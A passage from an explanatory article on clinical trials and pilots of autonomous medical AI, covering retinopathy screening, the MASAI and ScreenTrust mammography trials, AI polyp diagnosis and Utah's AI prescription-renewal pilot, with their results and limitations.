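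The panel agreed on nine recommendations, including that trials should compare AI with existing care and check whether patients can get the follow-up they need. Two of the study's co-authors, Abràmoff and Wolf, were also lead authors of trials of autonomous retinopathy screening, so they know the technology well but are not detached observers.

Sullivan goes further and argues that researchers should compare the whole AI pathway with the whole existing one. A doctor who examines a retina for diabetic damage may also notice a swollen optic nerve, which software built for one disease would not report. The AI could therefore be more accurate for retinopathy but miss other conditions, and nobody would have measured that loss. Sullivan's argument seems likely to be right, in which case experts can be almost certain that AI reads a photograph better and still be uncertain whether AI alone should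 screen patients.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

The largest completed trial in this area, MASAI, gave AI limited autonomy. In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to that arrangement or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two.

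A radiologist still judged every mammogram with the AI's support, but the AI's score decided whether a second radiologist would read it too. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the reading work by 44%. Since standard screening takes two readings per woman, roughly 88 of every 100 women in the AI group must have had only one.

The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that AI was finding fewer cancers.

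The main outcome took longer to measure because it was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the result in January. The detection rates below come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

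| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. It narrowly met that standard. Choosing the margin is a decision about values. At the rate in the standard group, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and someone must be able to explain to those women why that would have been acceptable in return for less work for radiologists.

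MASAI is good evidence that AI can decide which mammograms need a second reader, but it doesn't show that AI could replace the first. The result also comes from one version of the software. When researchers compared that version with a newer one on stored mammograms, the newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to almost the same share of interval cancers as the older one. The newer version looks better, but a hospital using it has slightly different software from what MASAI tested.

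ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing AI as the only reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms, and that the radiologists did not see the AI's result. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had passed it. The cancers the AI would have flagged numbered 0.98 times those found with two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the researchers' standard for non-inferiority. But doctors at the conference still discussed the mammograms the AI flagged, so the trial tested it as the only first reader and did not let it decide alone whom to call back.

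In newer research, AI has chosen who gets an extra test. The ScreenTrustMRI trial covered women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated at high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This result supports offering MRI to the women AI selects. It provides much less evidence about the women AI did not select, some of whom may also have had cancers that an MRI would have found.

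In November, England announced a larger trial to assess whether AI helps to find cancers earlier. It is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). MASAI left open whether AI reduces interval cancers, and results from one country's screening programme may not hold in another's, so MASAI hasn't made the English trial unnecessary or unfair.

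### AI that diagnoses alone

In the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested fully autonomous software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at primary care offices. In 900 patients, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The FDA then authorised the software, the first time the agency had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

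If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with those figures misses about 26 of them and wrongly refers about 74 others. An eye specialist can correct a wrong referral, but a patient who is wrongly cleared has only her next screening to rely on. The software also could not grade images from about 4% of patients, so a clinic has to send these patients to a person and not treat them as healthy.

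The later ACCESS trial came closer to measuring benefit. It randomly assigned young people with diabetes to autonomous AI screening at the diabetes clinic or to screening by an eye-care professional, and everyone in the AI group completed screening. Part of that success probably came from doing the test at the clinic, which would also be possible if a specialist graded the photographs remotely.

A Canadian trial compared AI alone with a person using AI, which is the most direct test of whether human review adds anything. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 467 colonoscopy patients to have their polyps diagnosed either by AI alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the AI's answer. AI alone was right 76.3% of the time and the endoscopists 70.5%, a difference that could be due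 to chance. The researchers concluded that hospitals could potentially do without the endoscopist's diagnosis.

Matching endoscopists who use AI does not show that AI can safely act alone, because neither group did well. Of the polyps that AI alone judged not to be adenomas, more than a quarter were adenomas, and the endoscopists with AI did little better. A doctor who left polyps in place because of these judgements would often leave behind a growth that can become cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* makes the same general objection, that matching a mediocre comparison group does not make a system safe. A trial of autonomous AI therefore needs two standards, one relative to current care and one for the minimum accuracy that patients are owed.

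### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The boldest current test is a pilot launched in January 2026, not a conventional clinical trial. In it, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Patients answer questions online, and the AI can send any renewal it finds appropriate straight to a pharmacy. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

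The pilot broadly follows the staged route. Doctronic first reported that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, although urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, physicians then review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone, passing uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections.

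TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from five months in which physicians still checked the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions for which a physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Not all of these renewals would have caused harm, but there are enough of them to matter once physicians no longer check the AI's decisions.

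The 91% may also overstate how well the AI performed. The physicians based their view on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed whatever it failed to ask about. They also knew what it had recommended, which makes automation bias more likely. And 250 reviews are too few to reliably detect rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure someone, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 would include no such case.

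Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was in place, and in April asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which addressed the immediate concern but not the concern about the next phase. Health law scholar Michelle Mello added that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and that vendors might later change an accepted tool with less scrutiny.

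According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), the state had widened the experiment by October to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. With that many patients, Utah could measure patient outcomes as well as how often physicians agree with the software. Before the AI takes over a class of medicines, the state could randomly assign consenting patients to autonomous renewal or renewal by a physician, then compare how many in each group run out of medicine, suffer a drug interaction or end up in hospital.
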